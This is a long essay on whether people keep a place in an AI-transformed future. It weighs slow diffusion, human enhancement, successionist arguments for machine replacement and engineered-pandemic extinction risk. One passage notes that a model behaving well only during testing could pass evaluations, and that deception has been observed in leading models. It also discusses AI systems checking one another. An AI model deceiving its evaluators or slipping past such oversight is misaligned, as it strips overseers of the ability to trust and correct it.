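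Critics accept slow diffusion more readily than any other part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker does not have to wait while organizations slowly adopt a technology. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against Joy's engineered plague. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology.

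Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals and power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. Like Brown and Duguid, they fear the consequences of restricting the technology instead. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, yet encryption now protects online banking. They expect a serious attempt to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands to lead to permanent licensing of models and research. But they admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work well together, and that the US federal government is not known for such coordination.

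Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people turned to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and asked what they would turn to once machines replaced brain power too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens called for urgent technical progress on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor hold that keeping control of AI requires no technical breakthrough.

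They acknowledge that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems, would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something of this kind causes a discontinuity. He was not very worried about it, and the 2025 guide explains why: a system cannot remove outside obstacles, such as regulation, by improving its own design. This is plausible as long as the people and institutions that control those obstacles do not depend on the same AI.

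### When the technology can act within institutions

Brown and Duguid suggested, half-jokingly, that artificial life forms would remain more a metaphor for society than a threat to it, at least until they could survive a committee meeting, join a union, pass a law, engineer a cartel or reach an agreement among themselves. Their serious point was that people restrain technologies by organizing, which machines could not do.

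Machines can now do some of the work of setting limits on technology. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, can debate in ordinary language, divide up work and reach agreements. They can't pass laws, mainly because nobody has given them the legal standing. An AI system can still influence a committee without having a seat on it if the members rely on the system to summarize the evidence and draft the decision.

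This weakens the argument, because every restraint Brown and Duguid described requires people to notice a harm, discuss it and act. Some of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend already use AI to judge whether another system's actions are safe. The argument could still hold, because institutions have always relied on people with interests of their own and used auditors, rival parties and courts to check them. AI systems could check one another in a similar way, provided they do not share the same faults and people have independent information and the power to overrule them.

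Early testing is a less dependable safeguard. It catches a system that misbehaves openly, but one that behaved well only during tests could pass, and developers have already observed some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

A system that works as intended poses a different problem. They acknowledge that people will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the risk of errors to limit this. That reason for keeping people involved weakens as the systems become more reliable. People would then have to keep some decisions for themselves even when handing them over gave better results, which would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

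## The case for changing humans to keep pace

Ray Kurzweil thought people could keep pace with their machines by adding machine intelligence to themselves. He did not dispute most of the dangers Joy described, but he objected to Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies behind these dangers were impossible. He expected that routine biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb.

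### Giving up less and defending faster

Kurzweil argued that people would die if society gave up whole fields of research. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on bioengineered treatments had to stop because someone might misuse it. He also thought a ban would fail. Nanotechnology grows out of the trend toward miniaturization across all of industry, so there is no single project to shut down. A country that withdrew would commit "economic suicide", and the work would continue underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

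The economic argument applies mainly to a country that withdraws alone, but Joy wanted everyone to withdraw together under inspection. The argument about secret work is much stronger for biology than for advanced AI, because AI data centers are easy to spot.

Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous applications while continuing to develop the field. His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. He also mentioned banning replicators that carry their own instructions, so that each machine would have to receive them from a secure server. He would also rely on regulators, defenses designed for each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his plan, like Joy's, would reduce privacy. In a letter printed in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), he conceded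 that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself, but said it would give people more time to develop defenses. The novelist Vernor Vinge liked the idea but warned in the same pages against bans that can be enforced only with the forbidden technology, because the enforcers would then be the only people who had it.

Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. The claim supports his argument against Joy but also counts against his own proposal to remove some bad parts. He could answer that the Foresight guideline forbids one kind of design and leaves the underlying chemistry alone. But then people would still have the knowledge needed to break the rule, and it would restrain only those willing to follow it.

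Max More, a philosopher, co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that less cautious developers would refuse to give up even narrowly defined technologies, and concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. However, speeding up a whole field brings both weapons and defenses closer, so it helps only if the defenses arrive first.

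### The computer-virus analogy

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers built an effective "immune system", and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case. He reasoned that the low stakes lead more people to write viruses and leave defenders fairly relaxed, and that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator.

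The analogy is a good answer to Joy's claim that defenses have to be perfect, since antivirus software misses some attacks and networks keep working. But it does not hold when a defense fails, because the owner of an infected computer can erase the disk and restore it from a backup, while nobody can restore a person who has died of an infection. Engineers can also send a software repair to millions of machines within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even in an emergency. Joy had already contrasted network failures with physical harm, and a more intense response does not remove the difference. Governments responded to Covid-19 with lockdowns and exceptionally fast vaccine programs, and millions of people still died.

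Kurzweil's ratio of damage to benefit is weak evidence about the worst case because, like the record of failed predictions of doom, it comes from years without a catastrophe.

His longer-term plans would partly fix the analogy, because a mind running on a computer could have a backup, though it could also catch a computer virus.

### Changing by choice

More wanted people to absorb advances in computing as quickly as they appeared, through their organizations and by connecting devices to their bodies. Machine intelligence would then become part of them, leaving no separate machines to compete with. This could give people a place in the future in two of the senses used so far, by keeping them useful, since they would be as capable as machines, and in control, since the machines would be part of them.

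Joy feared that people would lose their humanity on this path. More says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that they could become something "no longer accurately described as human", but he denies that this would be a loss. He sees human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, and thinks people owe it no allegiance and may reshape it as they see fit. In his view, their moral standing depends on their awareness and intelligence, whatever their species. He regarded aging and death as a "serial extinction" already under way, one person at a time. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival.

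This position is consistent, but it relies on choice, which is often limited. An embryo cannot consent to its parents' selection. An adult whose colleagues all have implants may have to get one to keep a job. People who never wanted to be enhanced would share the risks of developing the technology.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he respected. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He had also said that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Hillis was probably right that people would adapt, but people can also get used to bad conditions, including the comfortable captivity that Kaczynski described. And few people would experience the changes as gradual if, as Kurzweil forecast, the twenty-first century brought as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000.

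### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands. In the best-known trials, a robot places an implant in the brain of a paralyzed person. The implant is made by Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk. When the person tries to move a hand, software turns the signals into cursor movements. In *The Merge*, a profile of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance writes that Musk expects humans and machines to eventually become one.

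Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). A healthy person conveys about 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Several participants reached that range, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These figures come from Neuralink's own announcements, and no regulator had approved the device for general use by the end of October.

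Neuralink is also trying to reduce the work of fitting the software to each brain. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers transferred a decoding model from one participant to another with 99 percent of it unchanged. The transferred model outperformed the second person's existing decoder. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that another participant used his implant to call his wife in a synthetic voice and to give instructions to the AI agent Grok. He was the only person to test these functions, and Neuralink had published no detailed figures for their speed or accuracy.

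The main limit on brain implants is how little information gets through. Better electrodes may not help much, because the brain itself may be the constraint. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people convey roughly 10 bits per second whether they are typing, speaking or playing games. An ordinary internet connection of 100 million bits per second carries ten million times as much. So far the implants have given paralyzed people back something close to ordinary control of a computer, which is a great benefit to them but no more than everyone else already has. The man who instructed Grok supplied the goal and the agent did the work, as it would have for someone with a keyboard.

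### Genetic enhancement

In embryo selection, doctors fertilize several eggs, take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. They add up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants into a score, and the parents choose an embryo partly by this score. The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is *i* × *s*, where *s* is the spread among siblings that the score can predict and *i* depends on the number of embryos. The value of *i* is about 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred, so ten times as many embryos increase the expected gain by only about 60 percent.

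For intelligence, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that a very good genetic score could predict differences among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points. Actual scores are much less accurate, and Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that selection with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points. Scores have since improved and companies have claimed larger gains, but many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos from a treatment cycle.

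Editing could give an embryo gene variants that neither parent has, whereas embryo selection can only pick among combinations of the parents' own genes. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had targeted only one gene, and he did not reproduce the variant he wanted. Raising intelligence substantially would probably take hundreds of accurate edits, each with a tiny and uncertain effect. Many countries also prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

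### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would copy a mind into a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model. If it worked, the person could think as fast as the hardware allowed and make copies of themselves.

The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a roundworm. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simplified computer model from it and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons mapped doubled about nine times in 38 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody has yet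 mapped even a whole mouse brain. Mapping a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or about 80 years at the same pace, though automation could shorten this considerably.

The main limit on brain emulation is that a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how learning and brain chemistry change it. For this reason, scientists still cannot reproduce all of the roundworm's behavior in a computer, although they have had its wiring map for four decades.

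Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, expected hardware able to emulate a brain to cost $1,000 by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. He expected the software to come from studying how the brain's regions work. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he called 2029 a conservative forecast for when scientists would have fully reverse-engineered the brain. Developers have since built machines that converse and write programs without that understanding. This is a problem for the plan to merge with machines, because capable AI has arrived well before the means of upgrading people.

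### Twenty years against a few months

Embryo selection gives a child one improvement at the start of life, while machines keep improving. Parents who selected an embryo in late 2026 would have a baby in 2027 and a twenty-year-old in 2047. AI developers release new leading models every few months. Even at two a year, the child would start work alongside a system about 40 models later than the one available when the parents chose the embryo. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every year, and twenty such doublings would multiply it by about a million. He thought programmers' productivity doubled only every six years, which would still mean a tenfold increase by the child's twentieth birthday. Nobody can convert these figures into IQ points.

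Adults could get implants much sooner, but few have them. If the number of Neuralink participants doubled every year from 21 in January 2026, it would pass a million in 2041. That would be about one person in 8,000.

AI might progress more slowly than this, or institutions might take decades to adopt it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. AI might also speed up neuroscience enough for people to catch up. Even then, people would need some other way to stay safe and in control until merging is possible. Supporters of enhancement therefore have a reason to want slower AI development, even though Kurzweil and More argued for speed.

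### Whether people would survive the change

Joy thought it likely that a being downloaded into a machine would not be the original person, or human in any sense people understand. More's reply starts from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. He thinks the same mind and personality might persist if surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with artificial parts that did the same job. Kurzweil likewise challenged skeptics to say at what point in such a series of replacements a mind would stop being conscious.

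Nobody has a convincing answer, but this does not prove that the person survives. Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, yet the two are different. Current mapping methods are also not gradual. Researchers cut a dead brain into thin slices, so an emulation based on those slices would be a copy of someone who had died. If a better scanner left the original alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the one in the body would still face death. Kurzweil accepts that no instrument can detect subjective experience without philosophical assumptions. The copy's sincere claim to be the same person would therefore not settle the matter.

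### Unequal humans

Joy also feared that genetic engineering would divide people into "several separate and unequal species" and undermine the equality on which democracy rests. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar worry about the rich, Kurzweil answered that falling prices would soon make all these technologies almost free, as they had made information on the web. This is plausible for software, but implants require brain surgery and embryo selection requires fertility treatment, and the prices of these procedures don't fall as computer chip prices do. Even if embryo selection became cheap, people born before then could not benefit from it themselves.

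More himself expects people to be at different stages of enhancement at the same time. He would give equal status to beings with similar levels of awareness and personhood. This protects a machine or an animal with a humanlike mind, but it may not protect an ordinary human among much more capable beings. He could answer that everyone above some minimum counts equally. But the enhanced majority would have to accept that rule, and the unenhanced might be unable to enforce it.

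The philosopher Michael Sandel has argued that enhancement would weaken solidarity, since people who see their talents as luck are more willing to share the rewards. In *Transdisciplinarity and the Unity of Knowledge*, More dismissed worries about lost humility, responsibility and solidarity as apparently based on fear of the unknown. But Sandel made a specific prediction about how successful people would treat others, and he could be right.

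### The slow part of a hybrid

Even if merging worked and everyone could afford it, the biological part of a hybrid might hold the rest back. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, raised a related objection in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, arguing that exponential change stops at the people who use the technology because their needs and abilities stay much the same. Kurzweil expects people to change too, but he also says electronic circuits are ten million times as fast as the brain's connections.

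Suppose a human-machine hybrid has to do a tenth of a task with its biological brain, and its machine parts do the rest 1,000 times as fast as before. The hybrid finishes the task only about ten times as fast, because the slow tenth takes up nearly all the remaining time. A machine with no biological brain finishes it 1,000 times as fast. An employer would have a strong reason to prefer the machine, and the hybrid would have a reason to use its biological brain less and less.

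One reply is that the brain supplies the goals, so removing it to save time would defeat the purpose, just as a company wouldn't benefit its owner by getting rid of her. This argument holds as long as the person has legal or practical control. But someone with that control would be secure without an implant, and a hybrid that lacked control could rely only on being useful.

Another reply, from More and Kurzweil, is to accept losing the biological part. In their 2002 exchange, More expected biology to become "an increasingly vestigial component of our nature", and Kurzweil regards the nonbiological part as a continuation of the same person. If he is right, people would survive the loss of their brains. If he is wrong, merging would slowly replace people, and a supporter would have to argue that the resulting minds were worth having even though they were no longer human.

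## The case for accepting machine successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1980s that minds could be worth having even if they were no longer human. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted, without gloom, that machines would take over from people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that human genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" after competing with one another for four billion years. In *Robot* (1999) he described the machines as humanity's progeny and wrote that people should give them every advantage, then bow out when they themselves could no longer contribute.

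This view is now often called successionism. Successionists think people should accept, or even welcome, machines replacing humans as the main bearers of intelligence and civilization.

### A comfortable retirement

Successionists disagree about what would happen to humans. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described a long, comfortable retirement for the species. Robot companies would do all the work, and voters would tax them to pay everyone a pension. Robots would have no vote, and Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. Superintelligence could grow freely there without endangering the people who had stayed.

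In this version humans stay alive and in control of Earth, at least as long as voters can control companies far more intelligent than they are. Moravec later expected markets to displace people, as Joy pointed out. But Moravec thought that whether humans would lose their place at all was partly a matter of viewpoint. In 1993, and again in the 1995 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he wrote that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or, seen differently, transformed itself into something new.

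In *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, the American philosopher John Messerly (2003) welcomed the prospect described in Joy's title and attacked what he called Joy's pessimistic futurism. Someone can be glad that the future doesn't need people and still want them to be in it, just as parents can be glad that their grown children no longer need them and still hope to be around for many years.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

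Successionists often conflate three claims: that succession is inevitable, that it is permissible and that it is good. The first is a prediction. Succession is permissible if people could bring it about without wronging anyone, and good if it would make the world better. None of these claims implies another. Death is inevitable, but this doesn't make murder permissible. Someone who steals from a rich man to pay for a child's operation may do good and still wrong the man. A couple who decide not to have children do nothing wrong, whether or not their decision makes the world better.

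The best-known argument that succession is inevitable comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He made the same points in a speech that month, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

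The last step is the least secure. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans don't run most countries or own most companies. Power also comes from votes, property and alliances, and Moravec's pensioners rely on these to control their machines. Sutton could reply that these advantages won't last once AI is as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees. He may be right, but he sets no time limit, so nothing that happens in the next century could prove him wrong. He also told Patel that power would pass to AI *or* to augmented humans, which makes his conclusion broader than it first sounds.

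In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests seeing AI as a step that the universe was bound to take, and concludes that people should welcome it with courage and pride. But inevitability would only make resistance useless; it wouldn't give people a reason to welcome the outcome. And if succession were inevitable, there would be little point in urging people not to resist it, as Sutton did in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

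Sutton was more careful with Patel, and said that succession could turn out well or badly. He suggested that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said that humanity's record was poor, so he was open to change. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Patel wanted developers to give AI good values, as parents try to do for their children, even though people don't agree on what morality requires. Sutton largely accepted this, and added that any change should be voluntary.

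### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, gave the most careful argument that succession would be good. It can be set out like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
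3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans, and would need fewer resources.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually, at little cost to anyone now alive.
6. There is no weighty reason to prefer that humans continue.
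7. So once such creatures are possible, people should engineer their own extinction and give the resources to them.

Shiller supports the fourth premise with a comparison to climate policy. Most people think it would be wrong to adopt a policy that warms the planet for a small economic gain. But the policy would also change who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so the people who suffered from the warming would owe their existence to the policy and would not be worse off because of it. If the policy is still wrong, the reason must be that people should not choose a future with much less well-being over one with more. Shiller sees no good way to accept this while denying that people should choose the better future when they can do so with little sacrifice.

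This is a good argument against ignoring future people. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, that artificial creatures could have much better lives, and the sixth, that people have no overriding reason to prefer their own kind. Someone who accepts the other premises can still reject extinction by denying either of these.

Shiller answers several objections to machine successors. One is that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and the slow progress of human enhancement so far supports him. To the objection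 that humans add to the world's diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve what humans add.

That concession matters more than Shiller suggests, because if small communities can stay, his argument is about who should get most of the resources. He assumes machines and humans would compete for one planet's resources. But Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, and machines don't need air or farmland. If they could live in space, as Moravec expected, they would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to humans, and could have their better lives without anyone having to die out.

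Shiller also mentions, and finds about as plausible, the stronger thesis that people should replace all animal life on Earth as well, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is false. Shiller accepts that his argument can be read that way, but says that anyone who rejects the conclusion must explain which premise is false.

### Who chooses the successor

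Shiller's argument requires someone to design the creatures, check that their lives are good and decide when to hand over the resources. Sutton's argument depends on nobody being in charge, because he expects competition to bring about succession regardless of what people want. The two arguments therefore support each other much less than they seem to. If competition picks the successors, the winners need not be valuable, just as weeds, tumors and dishonest firms can do well at the expense of something better.

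Some successionists treat winning itself as a sign of value. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded one such movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), in 2022. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. He has also written that the universe favors matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy. But a forest fire does this very well, so this ability alone does not make something a desirable successor.

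Other successionists reject this kind of reasoning. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed that a formula must be wrong if it ranks a uniform cloud of gas above everything else. But the reader argued that successionists don't have to maximize anything and could prefer one particular kind of mind to humans. This avoids the absurd results, but they would then need a way to ensure that this mind, rather than a more aggressive competitor, inherited the world.

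### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

If machines have no experiences, replacing humans with them would produce the planet George Eliot imagined, full of intricate activity that nobody is aware of. Shiller assumes that machines could be conscious and defends this assumption only in a footnote. He argues that artificial parts increasingly do what neurons do, so engineers should eventually be able to build creatures that behave like people, and for similar reasons. People already use similar evidence to infer that animals have experiences.

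The inference is weaker for today's AI. Dogs don't learn to yelp by reading about pain, but language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so they could produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Their internal workings also differ greatly from a brain's. These differences don't show that machines can't be conscious, and Shiller warns that resting a whole case on machines lacking experiences is precarious, because better science might prove it wrong.

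Some successionists seem not to mind if humans die out. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told the *Vox* journalist that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library also preserves human text, and it would be a poor substitute for humanity if nobody were left to read it. The organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, had a better argument. He described consciousness as a flame that humans carry and that AI might carry much further. By his reasoning, replacing humans with AI that isn't conscious would be a disaster.

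Conscious machines could also have bad lives. Developers now train an AI system on data, test how it behaves and try to correct what they don't like, without fully understanding what goes on inside it. This differs from Shiller's assumption that designers will choose their creatures' traits, and from the age of design that Sutton told Patel the world was entering, in which people understand the minds they make. If a system trained this way could suffer, its makers might not notice, and a company could make a million copies that suffer too.

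Even if people had full control over the design of their machine successors, they would have to agree on what a good life is. Moravec thought it acceptable to build robots that enjoy serving people, while Sutton thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Moravec's contented servants would have good lives if only pleasure matters, but not if freedom matters too.

### Consent

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He says that nobody should stop people from having children, and that humanity could end because each generation chose to have so few children that the next was much smaller. He adds that the final humans needn't be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny.

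However, voluntary extinction would require almost everyone, in nearly every group on Earth, to keep choosing it for generations. Suppose 99 percent of people decided to have no children. The other 1 percent would number about 80 million. If they and their descendants had three children per couple, the population would return to eight billion in roughly 350 years. A few religious communities with large families would be enough to prevent extinction. Voluntary extinction would be permissible on Shiller's terms, but it almost certainly won't happen.

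In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could succeed mainly by force or trickery. At the New York symposium, a biologist was enthusiastic about merging people with AI and letting it direct its own evolution, but he expected only a select group of humans to make it through. He did not explain who would select them or what the others would be told.

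Sutton thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way, and he pointed out to Patel that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway. But building a successor also imposes a future on everyone else, and a far more permanent one than any government could. Nor does having little say in public affairs mean that people have agreed to give up the say they still have.

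A milder proposal avoids most of this difficulty. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating them could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after their own. His argument doesn't require people to stop having human children.

### Preferring one's own kind

Shiller compares attachment to the human species with bias in favor of one's own race or sex. Google co-founder Larry Page similarly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over.

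The English philosopher Bernard Williams had already answered this kind of charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. He argued that people value things from their own point of view, and can treat "she is a human being" as a reason to help someone without first proving that humans rank highly in the universe. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans. Someone who thinks all loyalty to humans is prejudice ought to help the aliens, but Williams thought it fair to ask that person which side they were on.

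Siding with humans need not be prejudice, though racists have also asked people whose side they were on. Loyalty to a group doesn't excuse harming outsiders, and it would not justify cruelty to a conscious machine. But Shiller's creatures don't exist yet, so people who decide not to make way for them harm nobody. Similarly, a mother who wouldn't exchange her baby for one with better prospects isn't prejudiced against the other baby, and she can still think it deserves a home.

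The *Vox* article argues, much as Williams does, that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". It also criticizes defenders of humanity who treat human nature as fixed, because people have been changing themselves at least since farming altered their jaws. Partiality is therefore a better argument against sudden replacement than against slow change. Someone can be loyal to descendants who differ greatly from people today, as long as those descendants come from the people they replace and those people had a say in the change.

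### A belief that suits its believers

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard that it might end in disaster, and they build it anyway. This is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to see themselves as good. Successionism removes the discomfort by letting the builders see the disaster as a triumph and themselves as its heroes. It also comforts people who are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete.

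Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. One pointed out that fear of AI could be explained in the same way, since people who fear it may enjoy feeling that they know a very important secret. Kulveit replied that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. His reply is a fair reason to be suspicious when an AI developer finds the view appealing, but it doesn't count against Shiller's argument, which has to be judged on its premises.

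It is also unclear how far the belief has spread. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, but it was an invitation-only event on this subject, so it can't show what most AI developers think. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

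### The cost of waiting

Kulveit writes that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of succession, but that people are still far from as wise as they could become, and replacing them might destroy things that nobody yet understands.

A rough calculation shows how strong this point is, even for someone who cares only about total well-being. Suppose that a machine civilization would be worth ten times as much as a human one if its members were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Anyone who had to make a permanent choice now should pick the machines if the chance that they were conscious was above 10 percent. But people can wait. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a thousand years spent finding out would take only a millionth of that time. On these numbers, waiting is better unless one is already more than 99.999 percent sure that the machines would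 be conscious.

The calculation assumes that humanity survives the wait and that research can eventually settle the question. The second assumption may be false. If Kurzweil is right that measurement alone can't show who is conscious, people could be about as unsure after a thousand years of research as they are now.

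## Whether engineered organisms could end human life

The case for waiting to build machine successors depends on people surviving the wait. Joy doubted that they would, partly because he feared that someone would engineer a new plague. An engineered disease could plausibly kill more people than any war has, but killing everyone would be much harder.

### What it would take to leave no survivors

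In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) wrote that a disease could cause human extinction only if it infected nearly everyone and killed or sterilized nearly all of them. They knew of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this. Frank Herbert's fictional plague, which Joy had in mind, would end the species by killing only women.

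In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, calculated that if everyone on Earth caught a disease that killed 99.99 percent of its victims, more than 800,000 people would survive. He thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and they would have lost hospitals, power and most of their food supply. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilization could collapse without humans going extinct, because something else would still have to kill the survivors. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction would be fairly unlikely even after losses of 99.99 percent, since people could return to traditional farming.

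These figures assume that everyone catches the disease, but some communities would probably avoid it. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic by closing the territory's ports, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19, although neither is a remote hideout and Western Australia kept exporting iron ore. Researchers at the University of Otago have ranked 20 island nations by their suitability for rebuilding a technological society after an engineered pandemic, and New Zealand came second.

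A refuge has to close in time and stay closed until the disease dies out or people have a vaccine. Governments may hesitate because closing a border is expensive. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found that closure could be worth the cost in a very severe pandemic, but that only a worse one would justify a long closure or one that stopped trade. A disease that threatened the species would easily meet that standard, but people would have to recognize the threat early enough to close the border in time.

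Vermeer and his colleagues set out to show that AI could not cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out for some threats, including pandemics. They concluded that the main obstacle to extinction by pandemic would be reaching communities that isolated themselves. A lone human attacker could do little about these communities after releasing the pathogen, and an AI system would have to keep operating and attacking after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

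### Why diseases usually spare some of their hosts

Most infectious diseases die out before their hosts do. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, explain that when a disease spreads by contact, each death leaves fewer hosts to infect, and below some density of hosts the disease disappears. They cite a count of 833 animal and plant extinctions, only 31 of which could be explained by infectious disease.

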